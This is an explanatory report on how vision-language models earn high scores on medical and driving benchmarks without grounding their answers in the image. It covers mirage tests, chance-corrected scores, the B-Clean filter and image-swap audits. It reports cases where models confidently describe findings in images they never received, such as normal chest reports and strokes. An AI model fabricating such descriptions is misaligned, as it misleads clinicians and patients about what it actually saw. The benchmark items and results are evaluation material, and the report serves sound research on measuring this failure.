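# When vision-language models score well but misread the image: medical imaging and driving

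## What grounding means and how a high score can hide its absence

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a chest radiograph, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", often with a few sentences of explanation. It can also describe the traffic in images from a car's cameras and recommend a manoeuvre. Developers usually report a model's performance as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of images and questions with known answers. The most common score is aggregate accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, which counts all errors equally, however serious they are.

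Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mirage* that researchers have generally read higher accuracy on these sets as a sign of better visual understanding. But a model can reach a correct answer without using the image. It can also answer nearly every question correctly and still miss the critical content, meaning whatever in an image would change the diagnosis, treatment or manoeuvre if misread.

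### How a picture reaches the language model

Many current VLMs share the design that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes for its own model, in which a small network connects an image encoder to a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. In one family of models, described in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which makes 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a final step converts the remaining 256 vectors to the format the language model uses for words. The results are called visual tokens, after the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model reads and writes. Each visual token covers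 a square of roughly 56 by 56 pixels, so fine detail can be lost before it reaches the language model.

From that point on the picture has no special standing. In Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model from the same team, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", in the words of *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes

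P(next token | visual tokens, question, answer so far)

and training raises this probability for the correct token. Nothing in the formula fixes how much of the probability has to come from the visual tokens. If the wording of the question already makes the right answer likely, training has little error left to correct, and the model can score well with the image contributing almost nothing. Asadi and colleagues suspect that this is how models come to ignore images, though they call it a hypothesis and did not trace the mechanism inside a model.

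The training data is also weighted towards text. Qwen3, the language model underneath Qwen3-VL, learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen Team then added images in four stages totalling about 2.2 trillion tokens, some of them text. The first stage, of 67 billion tokens, trained only the network that connects the image encoder to the language model.

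Developers have reason to keep the share of text in training high, because adding images can damage what the language model already does well. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) mentions an earlier team that kept at least 70% text for this reason. A high share of text does not necessarily weaken vision. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) compares a 10% share of visual tokens from the start of training with a 50% share added late, with the total amount of training held fixed. The smaller, earlier share did better on all six of the team's measures, three of them visual. The team also reports that after fine-tuning on text alone, the model sometimes ignored its visual inputs, and that they then trained it on tasks that require the image. Evidently, a model that is able to use an image may still not use it on a given question.

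### Grounding as a dependence that can be tested

Grounding means that an answer depends on the part of the image relevant to the question. The usual alternative is the language prior, the answer a model is most likely to give based on the question's wording and the model's training, without the image.

It is hard to tell from a correct answer alone whether a model used the right evidence. For example, a pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which appears on a radiograph as a thin lung edge with a dark, empty area beyond it. A model that correctly answers Yes when asked whether a radiograph shows a pneumothorax may have used that edge. It may instead have used a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out, which shows only that somebody has already made the diagnosis. A model that relies on the drain could miss the condition in patients who don't have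 one yet, and they most need the right answer. The model may also have relied on the question's phrasing, because most questions of that form in the training data had the answer Yes. *Evidence-RL* (2026) likewise distinguishes target evidence, irrelevant visual context and language priors, and notes that all three can lead to the same correct output.

An image intervention changes the image while keeping the question fixed, to show which route a model took to its answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) based their audit of eight systems on this method in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) counts a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. This is a sensible minimum that catches a model relying on the language prior, but it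 misses one that looks for drains instead of the lung edge, because blanking the image removes both. Grounding in the stricter sense requires that the answer change when the relevant region changes and stay the same when only the surroundings do.

If the substitute radiograph also shows a pneumothorax, the answer should stay Yes, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. A grounded answer can also be wrong, because a model may rely on the right region and misread it. An answer therefore needs to be both grounded and correct.

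Anyone with access to a model can check whether it meets this definition by swapping a radiograph and comparing the answers. The definition leaves aside whether the model "understands" what it sees in any deeper sense, since people disagree about what would settle that.

### The benchmarks

The usual format in medicine is visual question answering, where each item has an image, a question about it and a reference answer. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, a small dataset in which fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen. They phrased the questions as they would to a colleague, and each had to be answerable from the image alone. With rewordings, the set contains 3,515 questions. Among the original yes-or-no questions, 405 have the answer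 yes and 406 the answer no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about half. This balance may not hold within a topic such as heart size or fractures, so a model could still benefit from a language prior.

ReXVQA is far larger, with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems, according to Asadi and colleagues. Part of its test set is private. They describe MedXpertQA-MM as 2,000 five-option questions at the level of a medical expert, of which 1,199 concern diagnosis, 448 treatment and 353 basic science. Choosing a treatment requires knowledge that no scan contains, so even a score earned without shortcuts on this set reflects both image reading and medical knowledge. Lau and colleagues had excluded examination questions from VQA-RAD for much the same reason.

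The driving counterpart is DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about frames from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives through Boston and Singapore filmed by six cameras around the car. DriveLM's questions progress from perception (which objects matter here?) to prediction (what will that pedestrian do next?) to planning (what should the car do now?). A model can also rely on a language prior for the planning questions. If most frames show ordinary traffic, "keep going at the same speed" will often be the right answer, but the frames that matter are the rare ones where it is wrong.

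### Accuracy when the finding is rare

Simple arithmetic shows the second weakness of aggregate accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest radiographs show a pneumothorax. Sensitivity is the share of present findings that a model reports as present, calculated here from the 20 radiographs with a pneumothorax. Specificity is the share of absent findings that it reports as absent, calculated here from the other 980. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

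| Model | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says No | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Cautious reader | 12 | 10 | 98.2% | 60% | 99.0% | 79.5% |
| Eager reader | 20 | 40 | 96.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 98.0% |

The model that never reports a pneumothorax gets 980 questions right and scores 98.0%. The cautious reader finds 12 of the 20 patients who have one, misses 8, and raises 10 false alarms, for a score of 98.2%. The two would look nearly equal on a leaderboard, even though the first is useless. The eager reader misses nobody but has the lowest accuracy, because its 40 false alarms count as much as 40 missed patients would. Whether finding 8 more patients justifies 40 unnecessary second looks is a clinical judgement. Balanced accuracy doesn't settle that either, but it does keep the 980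 healthy patients from dominating the score.

A model that never receives the image has a balanced accuracy of 50% on a given question, however often it answers Yes. If it answers Yes with probability p, it does so equally often for patients with and without the finding, because it gets the same words for both. Its sensitivity is therefore p and its specificity is 1 − p, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Lotfinia and colleagues found nearly this case in LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM that received the radiographs but answered Yes every time. On questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was 59.7%, above 50% only because most of the findings were present, while its balanced accuracy was 50.0%. On one block of 452 questions, chosen so that every finding was present, always answering Yes would have given an accuracy of 100%.

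The guarantee holds for one fixed question, but it can fail when questions about different findings are pooled. A benchmark might have 100 questions about fluid around the lung, 90 of them with the answer yes, and 100 about hernias, 90 of them with the answer no. A model could answer yes to every fluid question and no to every hernia question without using the images. Its sensitivity and specificity would both be 90% overall, so its balanced accuracy would also be 90%. Balanced accuracy is informative about grounding only when the evaluator computes it separately for each finding or makes all findings about equally common in the benchmark.

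Even then, the model may be detecting chest drains rather than pneumothorax. A model that detects drains reliably would score well above 50% on pneumothorax, and no score on unaltered images from the same hospitals would reveal that it was relying on the drains.

### Shortcuts before vision-language models

Image classifiers had this problem years before they were combined with language models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached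 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the radiographs and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the joint set. The networks could have used the same rule, since a network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right in more than 99.9% of cases from either source. The Indiana estimate is imprecise because it rests on 39 cases of pneumonia, but a second experiment also suggests that the networks relied on differences between hospitals. When the researchers made pneumonia about ten times as common in one hospital's training images as in the other's, scores rose on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found similar shortcuts in networks built to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs, and Lotfinia and colleagues list scanner artefacts among the signals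 that other medical classifiers have exploited.

In visual question answering, a model can also take a shortcut by answering from the wording of the question alone. Researchers working with everyday photographs noticed early that this was often possible. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* credits Agrawal and colleagues (2016) with showing that strong models could keep nearly all of their accuracy when noise replaced the images. Dataset builders responded by trying to balance the answers, and when Lau and colleagues tested the first models on VQA-RAD, they included all-yes and all-no answer sheets for comparison. Despite these precautions, frontier models still earn much of their score on medical benchmarks when the image is withheld.

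Unlike older systems, a VLM can support a wrong answer with a plausible explanation in prose. The pneumonia network of 2018 returned only a probability, so a doctor who distrusted it had no reasoning to dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a model, trained further on text alone, that gave the same answer to a VQA-RAD question for the correct image and for a shuffled one, and supported it both times with detailed references to radiological features. Asadi and colleagues obtained equally fluent explanations from models that had received no image at all, though they do not claim that models never use images. A VLM generates its explanation by the same token-by-token process as its answer, so a language prior strong enough to produce "Yes, there is a pneumothorax" can also produce a description of the lung edge that a radiologist would expect to read about next.

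## Scoring well on medical questions without the image

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford use the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. In a hallucination, the model receives an image but gets some details wrong. Their study measures how often models produce mirages and how many benchmark questions models answer correctly without the images. The two results need separate treatment because the second depends as much on how people wrote the questions as on the models.

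### Describing an image that is not there

The team's test for mirages, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and bird species. Each question asks about an image ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), but no image is provided and the prompt doesn't mention that it is missing. GPT-5 judged every response. The mirage rate is the share of responses that neither pointed out the missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

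Every frontier model tested had a rate above 60% in most categories, according to the University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a set of notes for a lecture on the paper. The notes list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a report in the standard format with clear lungs and no pneumothorax. Gemini-3-Pro described a large stroke in the left half of a brain. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked to name the tissue on the same non-existent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

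These rates depend on an automated judge, which might count too many responses as mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked the same judging instructions against human labels, using a smaller judge model, GPT-4o-mini. When the models had received a blank image, the judge and humans agreed well (at least 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the models had received a real but unrelated image, the judge counted far too many mirages. Phantom-0 supplies no image, which is closer to the blank case, so judge error probably doesn't explain the high rates.

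Small changes to the prompt affected the mirage rate. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose in all but one model. Models detected the missing image more often through consumer chat interfaces than through APIs, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. If an upload fails in a hospital and the software still tells the model there is an attachment, the model is in the condition that produced the most mirages.

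The invented findings also lean towards serious disease. When the team asked Gemini-3-Pro for a final diagnosis from five kinds of missing image (a skin mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide), 200 times each, its answers were skewed towards serious conditions, some of which would call for urgent follow-up. The test covered only one model, and asking for a diagnosis already suggests that there is something to diagnose. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image answers as if it had the kind of image that its training data make likely for the question, and that people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy. They assume that the model fills the gap this way and did not check this against any training set.

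### The mirage score and the part that chance plays

For the second measurement, the team ran models on six benchmarks with and without the images, using the same prompts. The mirage score is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. It averaged 70 to 80% and was above 50% for every pairing of model and benchmark, which means the images always added less accuracy than the models achieved without them.

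The multiple-choice prompts told the models that they *must* select exactly one answer, so a model that noticed the missing image wasn't allowed to say so. A high mirage score is therefore poor evidence of bluffing. But forced choice doesn't fully explain why models answer without an image. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, with a neutral prompt and no images. On average, the models gave a substantive answer 86% of the time and almost never declined; the other replies were empty.

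A more serious problem is that the ratio does not subtract chance. Take a set of yes-or-no questions on which a model scores 75% with the images and 50% without. Its mirage score is 67%, although the text told it nothing. With k equally likely options and no information in the text, the score is

(1/k) ÷ accuracy with images

which goes *up* as the model gets worse at reading images. A model that manages only 60% on yes-or-no questions has a mirage score of 83%. Even a model that reads images almost perfectly, at 99%, would count among those that gain more without the image than from it, since 50 is more than 49. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions in the version the team used.

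Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing them removes this effect. The table does this for the three models whose full counts Asadi and colleagues report. Guessing gives 20% accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question. On MicroVQA it gives about 22% by Ahmed and colleagues' calculation, presumably because some of the questions have fewer than five options.

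| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Same, chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
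| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The finding is weaker after correcting for chance, but it still holds. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro got more than half of their above-chance score without any image. Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, got a much smaller share of its score that way. Its uncorrected scores of 47% and 49% are also below the 50% that the paper claims for every pairing, perhaps because these counts come from a different run.

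### A text-only model at the top of a radiology benchmark

The most widely quoted result is on ReXVQA, the large set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, the model beat every frontier VLM and the radiologists, by more than 10% according to the University of Virginia notes.

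The model's developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it can't have memorised the test from the web. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were constructed. Training and test questions came from the same source, so patterns learned from the training questions also worked on the test. A radiologist reads the X-ray and has no reason to study the statistics of the answer options. The result therefore shows that a model can score very high on ReXVQA without doing any radiology. It isn't evidence that a small language model is better at radiology than a radiologist.

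Models can score well above chance without the image even if they have had no special training. Ahmed and colleagues tested five general models on 500 ReXVQA questions. The models averaged 61% without images and 74% with them, while guessing would give about 25%.

Evaluators have long checked for such shortcuts by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this check with silent removal, in which the model isn't told that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in 5. The team concludes that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess, so the usual check may understate the problem. However, the guessing prompt also asked GPT-5.1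 to write out its reasons, which could account for some of the drop. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, possibly because some of the questions were in its training data.

### B-Clean: removing the questions that models answer blind

The team proposes B-Clean as a way of repairing existing benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and list the questions each one answers correctly.
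2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

They applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Without images, the models correctly answered 456, 468 and 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, respectively. Removing every question that at least one model had answered correctly without images left 240. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those 240, down from 61.5% on the full set. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 63.5% to 22.1% and Gemini-3-Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%.

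GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options because of how the questions were selected. GPT-5.1 had answered every remaining question wrongly without the image. When the image makes no difference to the model, it tends to repeat its earlier answer, which is wrong. Suppose a model ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same text. On 1,000 five-option questions, it might get 200 right by luck. B-Clean removes those 200, and the model scores 0% on the other 800. If it picked at random each time, it would score about 20% on them. GPT-5.1's result is what one would expect from a model that can make little of these images and sometimes repeats its earlier mistakes. The shortfall is small (37 correct answers, compared with about 48 expected from guessing), so luck may also have played a part.

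Letting the models' own answers select the questions also removes some on which the image seems to have helped a model, and the paper's figures allow an estimate of how many. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images. Only 37 of them survived, so the other 604 were among the 802 that B-Clean removed. GPT-5.1 could answer at most 456 of those 604 without the image, so it got at least 148 right only when it had the image. B-Clean removed these because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without it. In total, B-Clean removed at least four in five of the questions on which the image seems to have helped GPT-5.1.

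Some of those blind successes must have been luck. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. On MicroVQA, the three models' successes overlapped only slightly more than if they had been unrelated, leaving 240 questions instead of about 219. We would expect more overlap if the wording of the questions gave the answers away. The overlap was greater on MedXpertQA-MM, where 514 questions survived instead of about 354, so the filter was probably removing more questions with a real flaw.

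Ahmed and colleagues applied the B-Clean rule to their own five models and ten sets of questions, and ran into the same difficulty. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would have flagged 70%. One of the models, GPT-5.5, gave empty replies, which can't be correct, to 79% of the questions asked without images. Ahmed and colleagues regard the rule as uninformative for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They trust it more for open-ended questions, where a guess is almost never right. For 17.5% of those, at least one model answered correctly without the image.

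The collapse on MicroVQA is still meaningful. B-Clean also removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, yet the three models scored between 67% and 73% on the rest. The images evidently help these models on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions but mostly not on the remaining MicroVQA questions. However, 15.4% is not GPT-5.1's "real" visual accuracy, though the University of Virginia notes come close to suggesting it is. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating cleaned scores as absolute and offer them for ranking the models that took part. Even the rankings need care. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro after cleaning, but only by about ten questions.

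Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between accuracy with and without images over the whole benchmark, which keeps every question. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, this difference is about 18 points.

### Questions that clinicians judged to need the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research started with 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*, each pairing a short case description with one or more images. They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image and whose text contained no clues to the answer. Often the whole question was "What is the diagnosis?", followed by five options.

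| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 image-dependent, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

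The small losses on JAMA are reasonable. Three clinicians who rated each benchmark found JAMA mostly answerable from the text, and a good case description should get a doctor most of the way to a diagnosis. The results in the right-hand column are harder to excuse, because GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image. Guessing would yield about 35 and would almost never reach 66.

GPT-4o arguably behaved best, although its scores are the lowest in the table. It lost one point on JAMA, where the text is usually enough, and scored 3.4% on the image-dependent questions because it often declined to answer, which counts as an error when accuracy is calculated.

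If the question text contains no clue to the answer, the answer options may still provide one. Gu and colleagues kept the correct answer but replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 33.1% after one replacement and to 20.0%, exactly chance, after all four. The original wrong options had therefore been helping it. Question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right answer, so the option that the others resemble may stand out. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the original list, since many of these questions are public. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5 from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options no longer fit the image.

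Without the image, reordering the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about six points, or ten questions, and did not change o4-mini's. When the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5 could have chosen it to abstain. Instead, its accuracy rose to 42.9%, about the increase expected from choosing among four options rather than five.

In a final test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairings of image and answer. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time. The team acknowledges that the replacement images, which came from a web search, may have been harder to read. On this evidence, GPT-5 often uses the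 image, and it can also answer a fair number of questions correctly without one.

### Replies and later tests

Gary Marcus soon called Asadi and colleagues' paper damning in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. Replications on other models and questions are more useful. Most of them support the central finding, but the size of the effect varies a great deal.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) measured how much each part of a question contributes to a model's score. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% from the answer options alone, 61.6% with the question text added, and 73.3% with the image as well. A 9-billion-parameter model given no images scored 53.8%, while MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM, scored 48.0% with the text, options and image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models answering Polish medical examination questions generally did better without the image than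 without the question text. This comparison somewhat understates the image's value, because a model without the text has to infer the question. The same models also beat chance from the options alone, a result that is harder to dismiss.

In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, a text-only control scored 55.3% on the full set of chest radiograph questions. By contrast, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* describes the questions in four medical sets, including VQA-RAD, as very rarely solvable from the text alone. But it used only 100 questions from each set, and one of its own models, after further training on images, scored 54.8% on those questions without the image.

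The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both tested by Ahmed and colleagues. The GPT-5.5 results are hardly usable because the model returned so many empty replies that only 805 questions can be compared with and without the image. A limit of 128 tokens per answer also cut off some models' longer responses. Across the five models, images added 36 points on VQA-RAD but only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues had found a gain of more than 20 points on MedXpertQA-MM for GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning switched on. The measured benefit of images therefore appears to depend on how much reasoning and output a model is allowed.

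Withholding the image shows how well a model could score without it, but not whether the model ignores an image it does receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone can't show this. Testing for it requires intervening on the image, for example by swapping it for another.

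## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

An evaluator can blank the image, swap it for another patient's, cover part of it, or erase the finding. Each kind of change leaves a different explanation of the result possible.

### Why removing the image is not enough

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four models 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state exam for doctors. They picked these questions by hand because each seemed to need its image. They ran every model ten times with the real images and with a blank placeholder.

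| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's drop as the strongest evidence of visual grounding among the four, but they also report that the drop was so large largely because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o replied to an endoscopy question that it couldn't deduce anything from the image. It correctly answered a skin question without the picture, using text that gave the patient's age and history and the lesion's size, colour and texture. Both responses are sensible, but only the refusal adds to the drop.

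The drop therefore depends on both how much a model uses the image and how readily it declines to answer when the image is blank. A model that never uses what an image shows would still have a large drop if it refused blank images, while one that reads images perfectly would have a small drop if it also guessed well from the text. The sample is also small, so Gemini's 2.4 points amount to between one and two questions. Felizzi and colleagues call the blank image a coarse test and suggest that images of a different disease would make a stronger one. They did not check whether the models had seen the questions in training.

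The result also depends on how the evaluator removes the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* compares several ways on the same 400 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with a plain grey image, 43.8% with the real image cut into squares and shuffled, and 34.5% with no image. A version of the model with further training on image questions scored 58.8%, 46.3%, 48.8% and 54.8% in the same four conditions, in that order. Both models scored about 13 points higher with the real images than with the grey image, but compared with no image, the original model gained 22 points and the further-trained one only 4.

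Lotfinia and colleagues showed why such scores are hard to interpret. They replaced every chest radiograph in their audit with the same patch of random noise, and then with the same photograph of a cat. Whenever the three multimodal systems that otherwise respond to the radiograph answered a question about a finding, they answered No. Their accuracy on those questions was therefore the share whose correct answer was No. One of them, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer most questions shown with the cat, usually explaining that there was no chest. Without any image, it declined every question about a finding. Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of the questions when it had no image, and so kept 64.3% of its correct answers, compared with at most 41.3% with the noise or the cat. A simple image classifier included for comparison reported the finding in 84.0% of the cases shown with the cat.

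These inputs are all very unlike the images in a radiology department, and the answers mostly show each system's default reply. A fairer test uses a real radiograph and changes its content.

### Two swaps and the difference between them

The audit has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs from 1,608 patients. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding is present, in the form "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?". The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph correctly. For each question about a finding, the team prepared two replacement radiographs, both from other patients:

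- In the same-label swap, the replacement has the same label for the finding in question. If the original shows a pneumothorax, so does the replacement, and the correct answer stays Yes.
- In the opposite-label swap, the replacement has the opposite label. The correct answer changes from Yes to No, or from No to Yes.

The rates cover only questions that a system answered correctly with the original radiograph. The *unrelated-image answer rate* is the share of those answers that stay the same under the same-label swap. The *opposite-label flip rate* is the share that change under the opposite-label swap. A high flip rate isn't enough by itself, since a system that changed its answer at random whenever the picture changed would also have one. The team therefore subtracts the changes that occur when the label stays the same:

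swap specificity premium = opposite-label flip rate − (100 − unrelated-image answer rate)

Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1,150 of the 1,852 questions correctly. It changed 48.4% of those answers (about 557) under the opposite-label swap and 25.7% (about 296) under the same-label swap. Its premium is the difference, 22.7 points.

A system that always answers Yes gives the same answer after either swap. Its flip rate is 0 and its unrelated-image answer rate is 100, so its premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. A system that answers Yes to every question about fluid around the lung and No to every question about hernias gets the same scores, even though this pattern can raise its pooled balanced accuracy.

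The premium removes this loophole because every question comes with one replacement of each label. Under either swap, a system whose original answer was correct is right about the replacement exactly when it does what the label requires, which is to keep the answer in one case and change it in the other. Adding up the correct answers gives

swap specificity premium = sensitivity + specificity − 100

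where sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, refer to the system's answers about the replacement radiographs. Qwen3-VL-32B's premium of 22.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of (100 + 22.7) ÷ 2, or about 61.4%, on those radiographs. On the original questions about findings, its balanced accuracy was 62.3%. The premium is thus a measure of how well a system reads radiographs once the question can no longer help. A system that looks at the image and misreads it can also score close to zero.

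This matters for one of the audit's main results, that systems which use the image keep about half of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. Those answers didn't necessarily come from the text, because a system also keeps its old answer when it misreads the new radiograph. But misreading alone doesn't explain the whole pattern. If Qwen3-VL-32B missed each finding as often as it reported it when it was absent, it would be right about equally often under both swaps, but it was right 74.3% of the time under one and 48.4% under the other. It evidently leans towards Yes for some findings and No for others. The image classifier reads no text and shows nearly the same gap, 82.3% against 59.5%, so such a lean can come from training on images as well as from language.

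The swaps also don't show which part of the radiograph made the difference. The team matched replacements on one label only, so the two radiographs may differ in other diseases, tubes and drains, and the direction of the X-ray beam (the view). A model that relies on chest drains to identify pneumothorax would still have a positive premium. On 680 questions whose replacements had the same view as the original, the premiums of the systems that use the image fell from 22.7–41.8 points to 16.1–33.5 points. Some of the original premium may therefore have come from differences in view, though this smaller set of questions may differ in other ways too.

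A looser swap can mislead in the other direction, making a model seem to rely on the image less than it does. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* replaces each image with a very similar one that has a different reference answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the two reference answers only have to differ, and they may belong to different questions. If the original question was about an effusion and the replacement's was about a fracture, both images could show the same effusion, and the original answer would still be correct. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this by choosing both replacements according to the finding in question.

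### What the audit found

The team tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five are VLMs. Two are language models that receive only the question and serve as controls. The last is the image classifier, which feeds the output of RAD-DINO, an image encoder for radiographs, into a simple statistical model for each finding.

Before running the opposite-label swap, the team fixed a rule for sorting the systems into three categories. A system "uses the image" if its premium is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It "ignores the image" if it never changes a correct answer under either swap. Any other system is "unstable".

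| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Premium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% (findings only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 | Uses image |
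| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image (receives none) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image (receives none) |

Gemma-4-26B's premium differs slightly from the difference between its two columns because the team computes it only on questions the system answered under all conditions. The two text-only controls have zeros by design, but LLaVA-Med-7B did receive the radiographs. Every system fell into the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital.

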